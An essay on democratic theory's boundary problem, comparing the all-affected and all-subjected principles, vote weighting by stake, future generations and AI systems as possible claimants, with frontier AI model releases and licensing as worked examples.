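Critics think that decision makers owe most people with a stake in a decision consideration but need not give them a vote. A job candidate, for example, has no right to sit on the selection committee, but can fairly complain if the committee never reads the application. Miller quotes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who says that being entitled to just treatment by other groups is "quite different from being entitled to participate" in their decisions. Miller thinks that anyone with significant interests at stake can demand that the deciding body give those interests due weight. Sometimes they should also have the chance to present their interests to the body directly, through a consultation. They have a right to belong to the body itself only in a still narrower range of cases.

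Stilz adds that almost every moral view requires decision makers to take account of the people they affect. If the all-affected principle required no more than this, it would be true but hardly new. Valentini doubts that even the duty to consider affected people's interests always applies. A hiring committee should treat candidates fairly and professionally, but weighing how much each candidate stands to gain from the job would defeat the purpose of hiring.

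The distinction is sound, and people often overlook it when they move from "this affects me" to "I should have a vote on it". But consideration depends on the goodwill of the people who are supposed to give it. Fung cites a survey in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked leaders of international aid and development organisations to whom they ought to be accountable, and to whom they actually were. The leaders said they ought to answer to the people they served, among others, but in practice answered mainly to donors and board members. The survey does not show that the people they served received worse help as a result, but it does suggest that decision makers, even those whose profession is helping others, tend to answer to those who have power over them.

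A defender of the principle can therefore say that affected people need some power of their own to make sure that others consider their interests. Stilz could accept much of this, since her international commission gives affected people representation and a right of appeal. The remaining dispute is whether that power must include a share in the decision. This is partly an empirical question about which arrangements work, and the answer could differ for aid, air pollution and AI.

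### Whether any general principle could settle the matter

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini draws the more radical conclusion that the boundary problem has no general solution. She thinks the right decision makers vary with a practice's purpose and circumstances, as her examples of the charity donor and the university department suggested.

She thinks democracy is better understood as a family of institutions than as an ultimate value, though people often treat it as the latter and ask which demos would honour it best. We have reason to adopt these institutions, including elections, universal suffrage and broadly majoritarian voting, when they serve other values such as equality, peace, stability and respect for basic rights. In a deeply divided country where nobody trusts anybody else, they might damage those values. Democracy is therefore one possible answer to the question of who should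 decide, and it would be a mistake to assume in advance that every good answer must be democratic.

On Valentini's account, the all-affected principle sometimes gives the right answer, but only by coincidence, because other considerations make that answer right. Suppose we accept the reply about rights and leave job candidates out of a university's hiring decisions. The principle then most naturally supports a vote of the whole department, but on her account a small committee might suit some departments better.

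She also tests it against two votes held in 2016. Valentini, an Italian citizen then living in Britain, could not vote in either the referendum on leaving the European Union or the US presidential election. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, since she could leave Britain (and later did) but nobody could escape the effects of a US presidency. Even so, her exclusion from the referendum troubled her considerably more. If people's claim to take part came from being affected, her exclusion from the US election should have troubled her at least as much.

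Valentini explains the difference in two ways. First, Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas giving the whole world a vote in American elections is not feasible. Second, EU citizens had moved to Britain on the understanding that they would keep certain rights there, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without their agreement. She admits that the second explanation is open to dispute, since every member state had always been free to leave the Union.

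The voting cases are weaker evidence than the hiring case. They rest on how one person felt, as she acknowledges, and a defender of the all-affected principle could use her explanations. Foreigners might have a real claim to vote in American elections that nobody can satisfy in practice, which would explain why they feel less wronged when they can't vote. The hiring case is harder for a defender to answer, because a committee is as practical as a full vote, and the principle still doesn't explain why either might be acceptable.

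Valentini's approach has its own weakness, which is that it works best where people agree on what a practice is for, but people most want a general principle when they can't agree on that. Nearly everyone accepts that universities exist for teaching and research, so they can argue sensibly about which hiring procedure serves those ends. People don't agree on the purpose of releasing a frontier AI model. A shareholder, a security official and a doctor in a country with few hospitals would each describe it differently, and each description would suggest different decision makers.

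### A new demos for every decision

Even if being affected does give people a claim to take part, it may be impossible to run a democracy on that basis. Frederick Whelan raised this objection in 1983, arguing that the group of voters would change with every issue, whereas a state's citizens stay the same from one vote to the next. Decisions about schools, for example, affect different people from decisions about a harbour, so each would seem to need its own voters.

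Fung accepts that people would belong to many overlapping groups and that the membership of those groups would change over time, but he does not think this is absurd. Many people already vote in national elections, sit on a school council and belong to a trade union. Dahl observed in 1970 that the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities, and that the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. Overlapping memberships can therefore exist, but they may be a burden, since Dahl described the people of Fridley as having "labored beneath" theirs.

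Fung also reduces the number of groups by giving people a claim on organisations. A company makes thousands of decisions a year, but its workers, customers and neighbours change fairly slowly, so it doesn't need to assemble a new electorate each time. *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle* (2017) distinguishes citizenship, which entitles a person to take part in everything a state decides, from being affected, which plausibly supports only a right to take part in the particular decision or set of decisions that affects important interests. Satisfying that narrower claim doesn't require founding a new state or admitting anyone to full citizenship.

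Fung imagines two neighbouring towns that govern themselves without harming each other. The principle gives nobody a reason to merge them. If one town then decides to build power plants that send toxic fumes into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. Fung concludes that the group with a say must change as the effects change. Membership only in one's own state seems to him worse, because it leaves people without a say in too many important decisions. So does a world government, because each person would have almost no influence over any decision. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, also supports the principle but denies that it should lead to a global demos or to votes for everyone on everything.

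Nobody has time to keep up with every organisation that affects them, let alone attend its meetings. Fung addresses this by counting several kinds of influence, which he illustrates with wages. Workers can bargain with their employer, or vote for a politician who will pass a minimum wage. They also have passive influence if generous welfare benefits make it easier to refuse bad jobs, or if their community has strong norms about how employers should treat people. An organisation satisfies the principle if it offers at least one of these forms of influence to everyone whose important interests it regularly or deeply affects.

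That makes the principle workable, but perhaps too easy to satisfy. Rejected job candidates are no longer a counterexample, since laws and norms of fair hiring already give them passive influence over the committee. By the same reasoning, an AI company could claim to satisfy the principle because its engineers had absorbed a general culture of caution, even if nobody outside the company had been able to object to anything. Fung admits that "influence" may seem an odd word for the passive kind, and he wants substantial room for the active forms. He leaves open the important question of how much of each kind a given organisation should provide.

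Warren relies more on powers that people can use when they choose. Citizens of a democratic state have equal rights to vote, speak, organise, protest and go to court, and they tend to use them when something important to them is at stake. Parents turn up to meetings about schools and patients campaign about hospitals, so people sort themselves roughly by how much an issue affects them, and no official has to list who is affected. These powers also work across borders to some extent, because an advocacy group can pressure a foreign company without either government's permission. Warren recognises that people with more money and education will make better use of these powers. Where nobody can respond to a group's claims, he thinks people should create a body that can, and he counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in this direction.

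Both defences depend on the right group forming in time. Fung accepts that organisations will often affect people who don't yet have any influence over them, but he considers this tolerable if the gaps are short enough, since reformers can then widen the group. That is reasonable for wages or town planning, where a bad decision this year can be corrected next year, but not for publishing a model's weights, which would be irreversible before the people affected had organised to object.

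## Who counts as affected, and should those with more at stake have more say?

To give people a say before an irreversible decision, someone has to know whom it will affect. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that this often can't be known in advance, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose.

Suppose a council must put a landfill in either the north or the south of its district, and the landfill will affect only the people near it. If only northerners vote, they will choose the south, which affects only southerners, who had no vote. If only southerners vote, the reverse happens. If everyone votes and the south loses, the northerners are unaffected, so on a strict reading of the principle they should not have voted. In every case, the people who vote are not the same group as the people affected.

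The trouble comes from taking "affected" to mean "made better or worse off than before". In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) shows that this reading has another odd result. A council that voted to leave a dangerous road as it was would have affected no one, because doing nothing changes nobody's situation.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone any of the options might affect, so northerners and southerners both vote. But he thinks even this is too narrow, because somebody chose the options. The council could have considered a site in the next district, whose residents are unaffected only because nobody put that site on the agenda. Or it could have spent the money on something else, such as vaccines for another country. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin restates his test as including everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision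 arising out of any possible agenda". In 2007 he had concluded that we should in principle "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted that this might be wildly impractical, in which case we should look for the closest workable arrangement.

Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz tests this with a decision that affects a thousand people and leaves another million unaffected. Even if the million vote at random, their votes won't cancel exactly. With two options, the gap between their vote totals has a standard deviation of 1,000, so chance alone would defeat a unanimous thousand about one time in six.

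The million could avoid this by abstaining, but Lagerspetz objects that real voters instead vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, and "nosy" preferences about how other people should live. If one percent of the million voted the same way for such reasons, their 10,000 votes would outnumber the thousand. He adds that if over-inclusion were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without wronging the small country's people, as long as they could still vote.

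### Whether a worldwide electorate defeats the purpose

Lagerspetz's main objection is that Goodin's reading makes the principle useless for its original purpose, which was to draw boundaries between decision-making groups. If everyone should ideally vote on everything, the ideal includes no such boundaries, so the principle can't help real institutions draw the ones they still need.

He argues that looking for the closest workable arrangement doesn't solve this, because we would need a way to measure closeness. Suppose it is impractical for all of humanity to vote on the fishing rules for one bay. A national vote isn't necessarily second best, with a village vote third. If the problem with a world vote is that most voters know nothing about the bay, a national vote has the same problem.

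This is a strong objection to using the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's later work partly answers it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), a chapter in Fung and Gray's edited volume *Empowering Affected Interests*, he argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because their most frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain dealings were with one another. Where people now have such dealings across borders, they have the same reason to share a vote. If only some of a state's laws affect them in this way, they might vote only on laws of that kind. This gives reformers something to measure, but the test is narrower than the 2007 one and may do little for a stranger whom a company harms once.

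Other defenders have tried to show that Goodin's conclusion doesn't follow. Arrhenius compares the options with each other rather than with how things were before. Suppose policy 1 would make group X 10 units better off and group Y 10 units worse off, while policy 2 would make X 5 units better off and leave Y as it was. Y has 10 units at stake in the choice, so it should have a say even if policy 2 wins. This test is no longer circular, because who gets a say doesn't depend on which policy wins, and it excludes people for whom the two policies are equally good.

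However, whoever chooses the options also determines who gets a vote. If an AI company asks whether to release a model in March or June, someone who fears the model has only three months of extra danger at stake, but they have far more at stake if the question is whether to release it at all. Arrhenius would exclude people who would have a stake only if the question were different. Goodin would include them because he counts everyone who could be affected under any possible agenda, but the electorate would then be worldwide.

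### Setting a threshold of probability

Another approach is to include only people whom a decision will probably affect. This can make the rule circular again, because a person's chance of being affected can depend on who votes. Suppose the southerners have a 60 percent chance of getting the landfill if they can't vote and a 30 percent chance if they can, and the rule gives a vote to anyone whose chance is above 50 percent. They qualify only while they have no vote, since getting one lowers their chance below the threshold. To avoid this, the rule has to be based on how likely each option would be to affect a person if it won.

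Even then, a threshold can leave out most of the people who will be harmed. In this invented example, a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights:

| Group | People | Chance that publication seriously affects each person | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers, who would gain | 2 million | 90 percent | 1.8 million |
| Translators, who might lose their work | 10,000 | 30 percent | 3,000 |
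| Members of the public exposed to cyberattacks | 1 billion | 0.5 percent | 5 million |

A threshold of 50 percent includes only the customers, and a threshold of 10 percent adds the translators. Both exclude the public, although most of the people seriously affected would come from that group. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent adds a billion people, of whom 995 million would probably notice nothing. Because the threshold applies separately to each person's chance of serious harm, it doesn't account for how many people share a risk or how severe a serious harm would be.

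Hultin Rosenberg (2020) argues in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* that a state's demos should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applying this test doesn't require guessing how a vote will go or imagining agendas beyond the state's powers. The demos would probably be small for Iceland and very large for the United States, which seems right because the United States can do much more to foreigners.

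This is probably the best of the middle options, but it is hard to apply to a new technology because experts may disagree about its effects. If "foreseeable" meant only what the developer actually foresaw, a company that tested its model less would owe fewer people a say, which could reward carelessness. The standard would have to be what a careful developer would have foreseen.

Arrhenius suggests that if we take probabilities into account, we should adjust each person's influence to match the chance that they have something at stake. A member of the public in the example would then have a small fraction of a vote. This removes the sharp cut-off but gives up equal votes.

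### Three rules for weighting votes

If people's right to take part rests on their interests, it isn't obvious why they should all have the same share of power. The most direct way to reflect those interests is to weight votes by stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's share of the votes on a decision should equal her stake in it divided by the sum of everyone's stakes, regardless of the votes she has on other decisions.

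Angell and Huseby illustrate this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who favours it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one, and each person loses on the issue that matters most to her. All three pass if votes are weighted by stake. Angell and Huseby base their rule on personal autonomy, so they count this as a gain in people's control over their own lives.

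The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to stakes. They argued that the usual case for equal votes, which appeals to equal respect, assumes that people have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal power can disrespect people whose serious interests lose to other people's minor ones. They would measure stakes by a theory of social justice, which could give extra weight to the worst off.

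Angell and Huseby reject that measure. They argue that a poor voter might use his extra weight to elect a president whose policies make him poorer, which would give him even more weight at the next election. The measure also assumes a view of what justice requires, which is one of the things people vote on. They also object that someone who is only slightly affected but worse off could count as having a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on the result. That objection may be unfair. Brighouse and Fleurbaey speak of "the impact of decisions on individual advantage", so a decision with little impact should presumably create little stake.

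In 2014, Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed that everyone get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them, in fractions that add up to one. Someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both places, but would have only part of a vote in each. They wanted to stop people with more property from getting more votes.

Goodin and Tanasoca want to equalise people's power over the world. A vote in a powerful country gives more of that power, so they would give its voters less weight elsewhere. Angell and Huseby object that this would give people with equal stakes an unequal say. Suppose a French voter and a Swedish voter each fall in love with someone in Australia and acquire the same interest in its border rules. The French voter would get less weight in Australia because France is a nuclear power.

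Equal votes are still the usual practice. Goodin notes in a chapter of Fung and Gray's volume that laws affect some citizens much more than others, but we still think each citizen should have one vote on all of them. The best argument for equal votes is probably that nobody has to judge whose life a law will change most.

### Sixty who gain and forty who lose

Equal voting and stake-weighted voting can give opposite results. Suppose a hundred people vote on a proposal that would make sixty of them better off by 1 unit each and forty worse off by 3 units each. With equal votes, it passes by 60 to 40. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, it fails by 120 to 60.

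The proposal would have left the group 60 units worse off overall, and the weighted vote prevents that loss. In a choice between two options, a weighted vote always selects the one with the higher total benefit if people vote for their own interests and the weights match their stakes, because the side with more at stake in total has more weight.

Under Goodin and Tanasoca's budget, the result depends on what else people are voting on. Suppose each of the sixty spends three-tenths of a vote on this proposal, 18 in total. If the forty have no other serious concerns, they can each spend a whole vote and win by 40 to 18. If they face three equally serious proposals and divide their votes evenly, they cast about 13 votes on each and lose this one. The rule is hardest on people who face several serious threats at once, which seems backwards.

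Lagerspetz thinks that only harms, not benefits, can give people a right to take part. On that view, the forty would vote alone and reject the proposal unanimously. But almost any public project leaves somebody worse off, so letting only the losers vote would block nearly every project.

Weighting by stake protects the forty only because the other side has little to gain. If ten investors join the vote and each would gain 7 units, the proposal passes by 130 to 120, and the forty lose as much as before. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would have more influence under their rule, but doubt that the rich would dominate. They note that other people have interests in housing, recreation and the environment, and that a large sum of money may not be a large stake for a billionaire. They also suggest that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. That would help the poor,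 but it brings the rule closer to the priority for the worst off that they criticise in Brighouse and Fleurbaey.

### Who would measure the stakes

Whoever measures the stakes may in effect decide the result. The forty win the weighted vote only if an assessor puts their losses above 1.5 units each. At 1.4 units, they would have a weight of 56 against 60, and the proposal would pass. It would also pass if the sixty persuaded the assessor that they stood to gain 2.1 units each. Everyone therefore has a reason to exaggerate their stake, and people with the best lawyers will probably be the most successful at it.

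Angell and Huseby acknowledge that an official body might find it very hard to collect information about people's stakes and might have to intrude on their privacy to do so. A budget of votes is easier to run, because people show what matters to them by how they allocate their votes. Angell and Huseby reply that this is irrelevant because Goodin and Tanasoca were describing an ideal, but it is an important advantage for anyone designing a real institution.

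Arrhenius thinks we should use argument to settle what counts as being affected, much as philosophers debate what makes a life go well, and that no earlier vote is necessary. He accepts that reasonable people will disagree, and suggests that everyone might ideally vote once on a general definition for use in all later decisions. Someone would still have to apply that definition. The developer of a new AI model usually knows the most about its likely effects, but also wants to release it.

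Weighting votes by a simple proxy for people's stakes, such as age, can be hard to justify. In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Axel Gosseries considers giving older citizens' votes less weight, partly because they will live with the results for fewer years. Age is easy to check, but Gosseries finds the case far from conclusive, in part because a lower weight could damage older people's self-respect.

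A risk that everyone shares changes each person's stake. Suppose the proposal also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would leave each of the hundred people 1,000 units worse off. If a stake is the average gain or loss a person can expect, the disaster lowers each person's expected outcome by only about 0.1. The sixty who gain now have about 0.9 at stake each and the forty who lose have about 3.1, so the proposal still fails, by 124 weighted votes to 54.

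In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that we could instead measure a person's stake as the largest difference in value between the possible outcomes. If disaster counts as a possible outcome, each of the sixty has 1,001 units at stake and each of the forty has 1,000. If the sixty still think the risk worth taking, the proposal passes by 60,060 to 40,000, almost exactly the same proportion as with equal votes. So adding a remote disaster to the possible outcomes can turn a rejected proposal into an approved one without changing anyone's mind.

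If the shared risk is all that is at stake, weighting votes by stake gives everyone an equal vote, and the only question left is who gets to vote. When the risk is to the whole world, Goodin's worldwide electorate no longer looks absurd.

### People who do not exist yet

Some risks also fall on people who are not yet born. If everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, and our decisions affect future people, the principle seems to demand the impossible. Tännsjö replies that our political decisions do not affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense of "affect".

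His argument rests on the non-identity problem. A major policy changes whom people marry and when they have children, and so changes who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have existed if it had chosen a different policy. Someone born near a leaking store of nuclear waste might still have a life worth living. If the country had stored its waste more safely, that person would never have existed, so the less safe choice did not leave them worse off.

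Tännsjö still thinks some ways of treating the future are wrong, such as burying waste carelessly, but not because they harm any particular person's interests. The all-affected principle is about interests, so it cannot cover such decisions. For these, he sees democracy instead as a method for finding the morally right answer.

Critics of Tännsjö argue that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share some interests, such as not living beside nuclear waste. Tännsjö replies that no individual among them would be better off if we had acted differently, and that a group cannot have an interest that none of its members has. His reply is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that a leak doesn't affect the people it makes ill. The argument also applies mainly to the distant future. A decision about an AI model may have most of its effects within a few years, largely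 on people already alive, including children who can't vote.

In his chapter of Bowman's volume, Arrhenius imagines future people being represented perfectly, each by a "guardian angel" who votes in that person's interest with a weight equal to the person's stake. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, people who would live only under one option have a stake in it, and the option with the greatest total welfare wins. Suppose one option leads to 10 billion people with 100 units of welfare each, and another to 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each. The second group would win by 2 trillion weighted votes to 1 trillion, and could also outvote everyone now alive.

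If existing cannot be better or worse than never existing, people who would live under only one of the options have nothing at stake. Most future people's existence depends on what we choose, so present people would usually decide everything. Both results are unattractive and suggest that future people's claims don't fit well into a system of votes.

Lagerspetz reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Representatives give people a part in a decision only if those people can authorise them, and the unborn cannot. Appointing someone to speak for the unborn might lead to better decisions, but he denies that they have a right to such a representative.

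Goodin agrees that the unborn can't vote, but thinks their interests should limit what present majorities may decide. Parents can speak for their children because they know and love them. But if every family has two children, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives 256, but ten doublings make 1,024), and nobody can know or care much about each of them. He therefore suggests legal duties to future generations, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when a government breaks them. Such duties are more promising than proxy votes, because a ban on certain irreversible acts, for example, doesn't require anyone to guess how the unborn would have voted.

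### AI systems as claimants

Future people have interests but can't take part in decisions made now. *Defining the demos* argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and that not everything with interests is an agent. On that view, the ability to act is necessary for having a vote, but it may not be enough, since an AI system might be able to take part without having any interests that matter.

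A defender of the all-affected principle needs to say which interests count, for example only those of beings that can feel. *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) points out that existing AI systems pursue goals and are affected by regulation. If having a goal were enough to have an interest, the principle would already require including these systems, and viruses would have interests too.

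They conclude that the principle does not exclude AI systems simply for being AI. To qualify, a system would have to be both a capable agent and a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and it is uncertain whether any system ever will be. Giving such a system an equal vote would still be a problem, because its owner could make a million copies of it before an election.

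## What do the rival principles say?

Applying the all-affected principle requires estimating how a decision will change people's lives. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, is the view that everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in making it. Identifying those people appears easier than estimating a decision's effects. Dahl, who had praised the all-affected principle in 1970, gave an early version of its rival in 1989. As Miller recounts, he now wanted the demos to include every adult bound by an association's collective decisions.

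Extreme cases show its appeal. Goodin and Arrhenius recall in a chapter of Bowman's volume that in apartheid-era South Africa, only people who were not black could vote on laws that applied exclusively to black people. We can see what was wrong without measuring the effects of those laws.

### Being bound and being coerced

A law binds people when it gives them a duty, and coerces them when the state stands ready to enforce that duty with force or punishment. The two usually go together, but Sweden forbids jaywalking without setting a fine for it, so this law binds pedestrians without coercing them. A government that secretly authorises its agents to use force against someone coerces that person without giving them any rule to obey, as Abizadeh (2010) points out in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, observes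 that the literature contains many formulations of the all-subjected principle, which often amount to different versions.

Supporters usually base the principle on personal autonomy. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) takes its account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Coercion can damage people's minds or leave them too few options, though often it does neither. It always reduces their independence, because it subjects them to another person's will. A slave with a generous master may have plenty of good options and still lack independence.

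Abizadeh thinks liberals and democrats both demand that coercion be justified, but in different ways. A liberal asks whether the state could justify its laws to everyone as free and equal persons. A democrat also requires that the people the laws coerce can actually take part in the politics that produce them. A just law issued by an enlightened autocrat might satisfy the liberal but not the democrat.

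Miller argues more modestly that subjection exposes people to domination, and that a chance to speak and vote on the rules gives them some protection. This explains why being subject to commands, in particular, should entitle people to a vote. But Bengtson's objection to the all-affected principle applies here too, since one vote among millions protects the voter very little.

### Whether border controls subject foreigners

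Abizadeh argues that the all-subjected principle extends well beyond the people who can vote now, contrary to what many of its supporters expect. On his view, a democratic state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, through a political process in which they can take part. He argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with fences, armed guards, detention and deportation. He concludes that foreigners have a claim to take part in deciding a state's border policy, whether or not being affected by that policy would give them one.

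Abizadeh concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded". He argues that drawing a line between members and outsiders exercises power over the outsiders and removes them from the group to which the state must justify its power. One objection is that democracy means self-rule by a particular people, so a state owes this kind of justification only to its own members. Abizadeh replies that this assumes we already know who the people are.

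Abizadeh doesn't conclude that borders should disappear. Ontario and Manitoba have a border, but people cross it freely under a policy that federal institutions settle jointly. A state could even control its own borders alone if a wider body, in which foreigners also had a say, had delegated that power to it. No such body exists for the whole world, so he thinks present border controls lack democratic legitimacy. He leaves open what form participation should take, while *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* interprets the right to participate as a right to vote in the legislative process.

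Miller answered in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something but don't coerce them. As Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, a state that turns migrants away stops them from doing one specific thing and leaves their other options open. Miller gives the example of Jane, who tells Peter that she won't go out with him if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant, but will go anywhere else. She rules out one option without invading his autonomy. Similarly, someone who keeps an obnoxious neighbour out of the house owes him no democratic justification.

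Abizadeh replies that Jane's threat is harmless because she threatens so little. If she credibly threatened to kill or imprison Peter for going to that restaurant, she would coerce him, even though every other restaurant stayed open to him. In the neighbour's case, Abizadeh argues that a householder doesn't need a vote before locking the door, but the property law that permits it does need democratic approval from the people it governs. He also points out that Canada's law against murder forbids one thing and leaves nearly everything else open. If preventive laws needed democratic justification only when they left people too few good options, legislatures could pass many criminal laws without it.

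Abizadeh's argument is stronger than Miller's, but his standard includes a great many people. Miller imagines a Scottish landowner who threatens that anyone who lands on his remote island will be shot, and doubts that this coerces people who have no wish to go there. Abizadeh answers that most people have no wish to commit murder either, yet the law still threatens them with prison. If a threat coerces even people who will never want to do what it forbids, one state's laws may subject people almost everywhere to coercion.

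### Laws that reach abroad

Goodin developed this point in 2016, using the laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that some states apply, and sometimes enforce, worldwide. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for instance, prohibits anyone anywhere from giving "material support" to terrorists. If being liable to prosecution makes people subject to a law, everyone in the world is subject to this one. Goodin concluded that anyone relying on the all-subjected principle to keep electorates roughly as they are "will be sorely disappointed".

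Miller replies that this kind of subjection is merely hypothetical. He suggests that few people outside the United States would have known, before reading Goodin, that American prosecutors could charge them with such crimes. The subjection that gives someone a claim to a vote is the kind that shapes their life, by opening and protecting some options and closing others. A resident lives under thousands of laws on work, property, marriage and tax, whereas a law against aiding terrorists makes no difference to how most foreigners live.

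*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* tries to limit the principle differently, by arguing that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people "involuntarily and indefinitely subject to it". Song doubts that a similar argument from consent works, because most citizens never agreed to live under their state's laws, and foreigners can't opt out of another state's threat to keep them out.

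In Bowman's volume, Goodin and Arrhenius show that who should have a vote can depend on how we read a law's conditions. In 1917 the United States required men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. On a narrow reading, the law imposed a duty only on men of that age living in the country, so only they should have had a vote on conscription. On a wide reading, it imposed a conditional duty on everyone on earth, to register if they were a man of that age living in the United States, so everyone should have had a vote.

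A mixed reading of the all-subjected principle avoids both results. It is narrow about jurisdiction and wide about everything else, so a Swedish seat-belt law subjects everyone in Sweden, including people who never drive, but no one elsewhere. The resulting electorates would be close to today's. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this argument is circular, because supporters define subjection to cover only residents and then use that definition to show that residents should have the vote.

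Miller's reply avoids this circularity by giving a separate reason to think that residents are special. But it requires someone to judge how deeply a state's laws shape different people's lives, which is very close to estimating effects. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think is needed as a supplement anyway. Being commanded would then be one especially serious way of being affected.

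### The state and the nation

Song agrees that a principle based on coercion leads towards a global demos, but treats this as a reason to seek a different principle. She thinks existing territorial states should bound the demos, because of what democracy needs to work.

Political equality requires rights to vote, speak and assemble, and enough resources and information to use them. States define these rights in law, settle disputes about them in court and enforce them. Citizens of a state have also learned to trust one another, and without some trust they won't moderate their demands or pay for programmes that help poorer citizens. Representatives also need to know in advance whom they answer to. Song expects that if the electorate changed with every decision, people would spend most of their time arguing about who could vote rather than about the decision itself.

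A world state would have stable membership too, but Song rejects it because it might become a tyranny with nowhere to escape to, make different cultures alike, and leave each voter with almost no influence. The evidence on how a country's size affects its democracy is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but a statistical study by Andrew Rose found that larger countries scored better on two common measures of democracy. Song objects that one of these measures rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, about a century before Swiss women could vote. That is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it doesn't show that large electorates are worse.

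The main difficulty with Song's argument is that a case for having separate democracies does not by itself justify letting each decide alone. Abizadeh draws this distinction for borders, using the example of Ontario and Manitoba, and it applies equally to nuclear tests and AI models. A stable electorate might be entitled to run its own schools but have to share control of anything that endangers its neighbours. Song accepts part of this and would let the other principles adjust the boundaries of the demos, for example by supporting votes for resident foreigners, as long as this preserved political equality among existing citizens. She also acknowledges that great imbalances of power between states remain, and these are much of the problem with frontier AI.

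Another view is that a demos should consist of people who share an identity, usually a nation with a common culture or history. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a people without control over admission could not remain a "community of character" with its own way of life. But identity is a poor guide to who should vote on the laws, though it may well help people cooperate. According to Goodin and Arrhenius, Hungary gave votes to ethnic Hungarians in Romania who were not subject to Hungarian law. An immigrant may also obey a country's laws for decades without counting as a member of the nation.

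It also matters who defines the identity. In the late nineteenth century, the British jurist A. V. Dicey proposed a political union of white Anglo-American peoples worldwide. His proposal won little support, but its supporters could sincerely have claimed to share an identity. Rejecting the union as unjust requires appealing to something other than shared identity, such as the equal standing of the people it would have left out. Abizadeh does see a limited role for borders that protect a minority's way of life from a majority that would otherwise always outvote it. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) notes that cosmopolitans extend solidarity beyond the nation to all humanity, which would bring back the global demos.

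### One AI licence under each principle

Suppose a country passes a law that requires any AI developer there to obtain a licence before selling a frontier model, at home or abroad. A company applies to sell its latest model worldwide. The principles would include these people:

| Principle | Who would have a say | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected | People anywhere whose important interests the model could seriously affect | It could change their work, their safety or their access to services |
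| All-subjected (legally bound) | On a narrow reading, the developer and its responsible staff; on the mixed reading, everyone living in the country | The law gives them a duty, or would if they developed such a model |
| All-subjected (coerced) | Mainly the developer's responsible staff, plus anyone else the state threatens with force or punishment | The state stands ready to enforce the law against them |
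| Existing state | Citizens, and perhaps long-term foreign residents | They share the institutions that make political equality possible |
| Shared identity | Members of the nation, perhaps including those abroad | They share a culture or history |

The all-subjected principle fits this case badly because an AI model can change people's lives without commanding them. A translator in Peru may lose her income to the model, and criminals may use it to attack a hospital in Kenya, but the licensing law mainly commands the developer and gives no orders to the translator or the hospital's patients. On the narrow reading, only the people the law restrains would therefore have a vote on it. The mixed reading avoids that absurdity but still leaves out the translator and the patients. Warren similarly argues, in general terms, that the principle captures one important kind of affectedness but remains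 tied to the project of making nation-states democratic.

If the country refuses the licence, foreigners lose access to a product they may want. This is less clearly coercion than a guard at a border, because the state threatens the seller, not the buyers. But Abizadeh allows that removing people's options in advance can coerce them even without physical force, and an order to block foreign users might qualify. The coercion version could then include would-be customers abroad when the state refuses a licence, but exclude the people the model endangers when the state grants one.

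Under the all-subjected principle, who gets a vote also depends on the conditions attached to a licence. If the country made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to use the model to build a weapon, then on Goodin's reading the law would subject the whole world, and everyone should have a vote on it. If the country imposed no conditions on users, or had no licensing law at all, hardly anyone abroad would be subject to its rules or entitled to a vote, although foreigners would be in more danger. This seems a serious problem with using the all-subjected principle alone, because a state could avoid giving people a say by not regulating what threatens them.

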